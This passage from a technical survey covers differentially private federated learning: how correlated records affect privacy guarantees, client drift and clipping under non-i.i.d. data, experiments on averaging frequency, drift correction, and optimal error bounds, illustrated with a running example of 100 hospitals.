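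In the running example, each of the 100 hospitals sends a 1-GDP update. Ghosh and Kleinberg's formula requires δ = 0, so it doesn't cover Gaussian noise, but the rule for one person's data at several clients gives a bound. At worst, if the patient's value were different, the sister's would be too, which would shift two updates instead of one. However strongly the two records are related, the attacker's test is no easier than at μ = √2 ≈ 1.41. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the attacker can detect the patient's value at most 41% of the time, compared with 26% for independent records. For an attacker who sees only the average, μ rises from 0.1 to at most 0.2.

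An outbreak can leak much more. Suppose one patient at every hospital belongs to the same outbreak and all 100 have the same value. An attacker trying to infer that value then faces μ = 10, whether they see all the updates or only the average. Averaging does not help because the 100 small shifts all point the same way. Each patient's own record still has an effect of at most 1-GDP on the list of updates and 0.1-GDP on the average, so withholding it would give a patient almost no extra protection from someone who sees only the average.

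### Pointwise maximal leakage

Saeidian and colleagues measure inference by pointwise maximal leakage, the logarithm of the largest factor by which a particular output can raise an attacker's chance of correctly guessing something about the data. For independent records, ε-DP is equivalent to limiting this leakage to ε for every record and every output. They prove that when records are correlated, an ε-DP release can leak almost as much about a record as publishing that record would, however small ε is.

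Their proof uses a database of yes/no records in which everybody else sometimes has the same value as the target. For example, suppose the target has a 10% chance of being a "no". Half the time, 100 other people all have the target's value, and the rest of the time their answers are close to random. The database publishes the number of "yes" answers with Laplace noise of scale 10, so ε = 0.1. If the published number is zero or less, which happens about a quarter of the time when the target is a "no", the attacker's belief that the target is a "no" rises from 10% to about 94%. Changing only the target's record would change the probability of such a result by a factor of at most 1.11.

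Saeidian and colleagues note that the theorem still holds if the chance that everybody has the same value shrinks with the size of the database, for example as $1/n$. The measure depends on the worst output, however rare, so this is less alarming than it sounds. With 100,000 people, the revealing output would occur about five times in a million runs when the target is a "no", which is less than the usual δ of 10⁻⁵. The result is a good reason not to present ε as a limit on inference, but it does not contradict the guarantee.

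### How to word the guarantee

For one round of the running example, a hospital group could write:

> The updates and their average are together 1-GDP, or about (4.4, 10⁻⁵)-DP, for any one record at any one hospital, against anyone who sees them, including the server. This limits the effect of replacing that record, whatever the other records contain and however they relate to it. It does not limit what someone can infer about a patient from relatives' records or from patterns the model has learned about people in general.

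If training takes several rounds, the figures should be the totals for the whole run. If some patients have more than one record, the text should also give the person-level figure.

A group that wants to promise a limit on inference has to state which correlations between records the limit allows for. For example, if each family has at most four members in the data, each with one record at a different hospital, and families are independent given what the attacker knows, the limit for one round is 2-GDP against the server and 0.4-GDP against someone who sees only the average. *Inference attacks against differentially private query results from genomic datasets* describes dependent records as common in genetic data, so a group using such data should count relatives before choosing the noise. If it cannot count them, it should promise only the limit on the effect of a single record.

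## Judging what non-i.i.d. data cost in accuracy

Most papers that assume i.i.d. clients need the assumption for their claims about error, because a model's error depends on the data. Lowy and Razaviyayn's privacy definition must hold for any data at any client, and their bounds on training error hold for any training records. They assume independent records only when they bound the error on new patients, and a common distribution only for their sharpest bounds.

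As a working rule, privacy has to hold for every dataset, while an accuracy theorem may cover only typical ones. If the data violate an accuracy assumption, the model does badly on a test and the hospitals can retrain it, but nobody may notice a violated privacy assumption, and the hospitals cannot take back what they published.

Noble and colleagues assume that no gradient is longer than the clipping threshold, but only for their error bounds. Their algorithm clips anyway, so a longer gradient invalidates the error bound but not ε. Auddy and colleagues' simulations do weaken the privacy guarantee. They compute the 90th percentile of gradient lengths at each client, use the largest as the common threshold, and ignore the resulting leak. If the clients differ, the threshold reveals information about the most unusual one. They suggest using μ/10 to choose the threshold privately instead. Under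 GDP, that would leave 0.995μ for training, so there is little reason to accept the leak.

### How differences between clients hurt the average

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Clipping for Federated Learning*, give an example with one parameter $x$ and three clients, whose losses are

$$\tfrac12(x-4)^2, \qquad \tfrac12(2x-1)^2, \qquad \tfrac12(6x+1)^2.$$

If each client takes one gradient step per round, FedAvg settles at $x = 0$, where the sum of the losses is smallest. If each client instead trains until its own loss is smallest, the clients send 4, 0.5 and −0.17, which average 1.44. More rounds do not help, because the clients return to the same three values every time. Researchers call this client drift.

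Drift causes a lasting error here because the losses have different curvatures. If all three had the same curvature, the average of the clients' best values would also be the best shared value. This error doesn't arise with identical clients, because they all move toward the same point.

Clipping adds a separate error. At $x = 0$ the three gradients are −4, −2 and 6, which cancel. Clipping them to length 1 gives −1, −1 and 1, so they no longer cancel, and with one step per round the model settles at 0.5 instead of 0. Clipping can also reduce the error when clients train to completion. Clipping their updates to length 1 then moves the point where the model settles from 1.44 to 0.67, because it limits the influence of the client whose best value is furthest away.

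*Understanding Clipped FedAvg* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) splits the error from client-level clipping into two parts. One comes from random batches within a client and disappears if the client uses all its records at every step. The other comes from differences between clients and remains even then. The paper notes that this second part is zero if the threshold exceeds the length of every client's expected update or if all the expected updates are the same. Equal length is enough, since clipping then shrinks all the updates by the same factor.

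To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues clipped updates to half their average length, without adding noise. Each client had 500 images of handwritten digits, either balanced across the ten digits or with 460 images from two of them. Clipping lowered the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier, by 0.19% with balanced clients and 3.60% with unbalanced ones. For ResNet-18, a deeper network, the drops were 0.02% and 0.10%, because its clients' updates were closer in length. A similar comparison on CIFAR-10 is less informative. As the paper describes it, the "non-i.i.d." clients had 50 images instead of 500, with the same balance of classes, so the comparison mainly shows the effect of having less data.

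Noise reversed this ranking. With 1,920 unbalanced clients and a client-level ε of 1.5, noise lowered AlexNet's accuracy by another 0.16%. It lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 3.76% even at ε = 5, because a large, deep network is more sensitive to noise in its parameters.

Noise also limits the number of rounds. Frequent averaging corrects drift, but every round adds to the privacy loss. Noble and colleagues show the conflict on synthetic data with very different clients. They fixed the noise level and ran as many rounds as a total ε of 3 allowed, using their drift-correcting algorithm:

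| Local steps per round | Rounds allowed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 542 | 27.4% |
| 5 | 488 | 45.5% |
| 20 | 324 | 42.5% |
| 40 | 72 | 21.8% |

With one local step the model learned too little per round, and with 40 the budget ran out too early.

### How often to average: the experiments of Bhaskar and colleagues

Bhaskar and colleagues claim that one local epoch per round, meaning one pass through the client's data, is always best for private training. They gave ten clients a total of 20 epochs each, divided these between local training and rounds in every possible way, and averaged the accuracy over ten runs. The noise per batch was the same for every split. These are their results on MNIST for a convolutional network (CNN) and for a linear classifier on fixed image features:

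| Local epochs × rounds | CNN, no noise | CNN, ε = 1.2 | Linear classifier, ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 20 | 98.2% | 91.3% | 96.4% |
| 2 × 10 | 98.0% | 89.9% | 96.9% |
| 4 × 5 | 96.9% | 77.9% | 96.7% |
| 5 × 4 | 97.8% | 82.1% | 96.6% |
| 10 × 2 | 96.6% | 48.2% | 95.8% |
| 20 × 1 | 9.7% | 13.2% | 94.6% |

The private CNN's accuracy falls from 91.3% to 13.2%, close to guessing. But the last row is a poor measure of how much privacy reduces accuracy, because the same network without noise falls to 9.7%. One possible cause is that the algorithm as printed gives each client its own initial parameters, and McMahan and colleagues found that averaging models with different initial parameters works badly. This may not be the whole explanation, since a version of the network with a different activation function still reached 95.4% without noise.

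The rows with two to ten rounds are better evidence. In them, the noise-free CNN loses less than two points of accuracy, while the private one loses up to 43. Averaging ten models cuts the standard deviation of their noise by a factor of about 3.2, so frequent averaging lets clients compute their next gradients from less noisy models.

The linear classifier hardly needs this help. Its best result came from two local epochs, and on CIFAR-10 at ε = 3 it did best with ten local epochs and two rounds (51.8%, against 51.1% with 20 rounds). Its loss is convex, so the average model's loss cannot exceed the average of the client models' losses. The CNN's loss is not convex, so this bound need not hold for it.

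The proof that one local epoch is best does not work either. It bounds the damage from noise and clipping for one client in one round, and this bound is proportional to the number of local epochs $E$. But training for 20 epochs takes $20/E$ rounds, so the bound summed over all rounds is the same for every $E$. Averaging often is still reasonable advice for neural networks, but the support for it comes from the experiments.

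All of these clients hold random samples of the same images, so the experiments measure how noise interacts with local training but do not test clients whose data distributions differ.

### What more clients can and cannot fix

Bhaskar and colleagues also ran one local epoch in each of 20 rounds with 10, 25, 50 and 100 clients. On MNIST at ε = 2.93, the CNN's accuracy rose from 93.1% to 95.1%, close to the 95.3% of a single private model trained centrally. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 7.53, the linear classifier's accuracy rose from 54.6% to 62.7%, compared with 63.0% when trained centrally. The CNN's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose only from 39.0% to 40.9%, far below the 55.9% it reached when trained centrally.

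Part of the gain probably comes from extra data, since the clients' overlapping samples together cover about 65% of the training set with ten clients and about 93% with 25. The gain also comes with weaker privacy for each image.

Their theorem explains the gain by treating the $k$ client models as random draws from one distribution centred on $\theta^*$, the ideal parameters. The average then has the same centre and a spread of $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$. If the loss changes by at most β times the distance between two models, the probability that the average's loss is off by $l$ or more is at most

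$$\frac{\sigma^2\beta^2}{l^2 k},$$

which goes to zero as clients join.

This is where identical distributions matter. If client $i$'s model is centred on its own optimum $\theta_i^*$ instead, and the clients' random errors are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared distance of the average from $\theta^*$ is

$$\Big\lVert \frac1k\sum_i \theta_i^* - \theta^* \Big\rVert^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{k}.$$

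Adding clients shrinks the second term, so the privacy noise still averages out. The first term stays unless the clients' differences happen to cancel. If many copies of the three clients in the example above all trained to completion, the average would approach 1.44 instead of 0.

Client models may not be centred on $\theta^*$ even when their data are identically distributed, because a model trained on few records is biased. Auddy and colleagues assume that all records come from one distribution and find that the squared error of one-round FedAvg still includes a term of order $d^2/n^2$, for $d$ parameters and $n$ records per client, which does not depend on the number of clients. In their simulations with 20,000 records in total, FedAvg's error rose sharply as they split the records among more clients.

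### Correcting drift without spending privacy

DP-SCAFFOLD, the algorithm of Noble and colleagues, makes clients compensate for their own bias. Each client keeps $c_i$, the average of its noisy gradients from the last round it joined, and the server keeps $c$, an estimate of the average over all clients. At each local step the client uses

$$\text{noisy gradient} - c_i + c.$$

In the three-client example, the values of $c_i$ at $x = 0$ would be −4, −2 and 6, and $c$ would be 0. Without noise, every corrected gradient is then zero, so the model stays at the right answer however many local steps the clients take.

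The correction needs no extra privacy budget, because $c_i$ comes only from noisy gradients that the privacy accounting already covers, but it doubles the size of each message.

For convex losses, Noble and colleagues show that differing clients add error terms to private FedAvg. With $k$ clients, $T$ rounds and a fraction $l$ of the clients in each round, these terms are of order

$$G\sqrt{\frac{1-l}{l\,k\,T}} + \frac{G^{2/3}}{T^{2/3}},$$

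where $G$ measures how much the clients' gradients differ. More local steps do not reduce them, and private training cannot simply add rounds. The bound for DP-SCAFFOLD has no terms in $G$.

In experiments with 50 local steps per round, DP-SCAFFOLD clearly beat private FedAvg when the clients differed, on both a convex model and a small neural network. Both algorithms have the same privacy loss for the same noise, so the comparison is fair. However, the stated budgets give weak privacy protection. The ε of 11.4 for handwritten characters with 40 clients holds only against outsiders, and by the paper's formula the ε against the server is on the order of 14 times larger.

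### The best error that any method can reach

For record-level privacy against the server and convex losses, the theory is nearly complete. Error here means how much worse the model does on new records than the best single shared model. Lowy and Razaviyayn proved in 2021 that with $k$ i.i.d. clients the best achievable error, apart from constants and logarithms, is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{kn}} + \frac{\sqrt d}{\varepsilon\, n\sqrt k}.$$

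The first term is the loss in accuracy from having limited data, and the second is the loss from privacy. For 100 hospitals with 1,000 records each, 10,000 parameters and ε = 1, they are about 0.003 and 0.01.

When the clients differed, their algorithm only achieved the second term raised to the power 4/5, which is about 0.025 in this example. Whether differing data had to worsen the error rate remained open until *Private Heterogeneous Federated Learning Without a Trusted Server Revisited* (Gao, Lowy et al., 2024) gave an algorithm that reaches the i.i.d. rate for arbitrarily different clients. No method can improve on this rate in general, because i.i.d. clients are one of the cases the new algorithm covers.

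The clients send averaged noisy gradients instead of locally trained models, which prevents client drift. Training runs in about $\log_2 n$ phases, each of which uses a fresh part of the records and penalises moving far from the previous phase's solution. The proof that this penalty makes the solution carry over to new records assumes that records are independent, but they need not be identically distributed. If $d$ is about as large as $n$ and ε is about 1, the method needs on the order of $(kn)^{1/4}$ rounds, or about 18 for the 100 hospitals. The earlier optimal algorithm for i.i.d. clients needed on the order of 100,000.

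The situation is different when the guarantee hides a whole client. Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, prove a lower bound that contains the differences between clients. Even with a trusted server and no faulty clients, the squared length of the gradient at the final model, which would be zero at the optimum, is at least of order

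$$\frac{d\,G^2\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2 k^2}.$$

If all the clients have the same gradient, $G$ is 0 and hiding one of them does not reduce accuracy. If they differ, the noise has to hide those differences. More records per client do not help in the worst case, because a client's records could all be copies of one record. At ε close to 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, ignoring constants, the bound falls below $G^2$ only with more than about 340 clients for 10,000 parameters, or 3,400 for a million. Client-level privacy is therefore much more practical with many clients, such as phones, than with a few, such as hospitals.

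| Result | Clients' data | Order of the privacy error | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowy and Razaviyayn, record-level | i.i.d. | $\sqrt d/(\varepsilon n\sqrt k)$ | Still the benchmark |
| Lowy and Razaviyayn, record-level | Differing | $\big(\sqrt d/(\varepsilon n\sqrt k)\big)^{4/5}$ | Superseded in 2024 |
| Gao and colleagues, record-level | Differing | $\sqrt d/(\varepsilon n\sqrt k)$ | Current, optimal for convex losses |
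| Auddy and colleagues, record-level, squared parameter error | i.i.d. | $d^2/(\mu^2 k n^2)$ | Current (2026) |
| Xiang and colleagues, client-level, squared gradient | Differing | At least $dG^2/(\varepsilon^2k^2)$ | Current (2026) |

The convex results do not cover neural networks. For these, *Tackling Privacy Heterogeneity in Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Xu, Zhang and Huang, 2026) bounds the error of private FedAvg by the sum of two terms. If $T$ now counts all training steps, the first term shrinks as $T^{-1/4}$, and the second, which comes from the noise, eventually grows as $T^{1/4}$. With a fixed privacy budget, training for too long therefore makes the bound worse.

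Their experiments suggest that under strict privacy budgets, noise can reduce accuracy more than differences between clients' data. They gave clients training on MNIST random budgets between 0 and 1. When the server picked clients in proportion to their dataset sizes, accuracy was 28.0% with i.i.d. data and 14.9% with data sorted by digit. When it favoured clients with larger budgets and datasets, accuracy was 68.7% with i.i.d. data and 67.6% with sorted data. However, this selection rule biases the model towards the clients it favours.

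### Choices for a practitioner

The hospitals can train a linear classifier on fixed features for many local epochs per round, which reduces communication with little loss of accuracy. For a neural network, one local epoch per round is a sensible start. Tuning should use public or synthetic data, because every trial on patients' records uses up privacy budget.

A lower clipping threshold needs less noise but distorts the average more when updates differ in length. A threshold of half the typical update length worked well for networks whose clients send updates of similar length. The hospitals can estimate that length from public data or by using a small part of the privacy budget.

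**Drift correction.** Control variates such as $c_i$ are worth the larger messages when clients' data differ and clients take many local steps. If communication adds little overhead and the loss is convex, sending one noisy gradient per round avoids the drift.

**Personalised models.** None of these methods helps a client that the best shared model serves badly. In the three-client example, the first client's loss is 8 at the shared optimum and 0 at its own. Such a client can mix its own model with the shared one. If its own model has expected squared error $s^2$, from limited data and any noise, and the shared model is a distance $\tau$ from the client's optimum, the best weight on its own model is about

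$$\frac{\tau^2}{s^2 + \tau^2}.$$

With $s^2 = 4$ and $\tau^2 = 1$, the weight is 0.2 and the expected squared error is 0.8, lower than with either model alone. A hospital that uses the mixture only internally can train its own part without noise. If it publishes the mixture, it needs to train that part with noise and include it in the privacy accounting.
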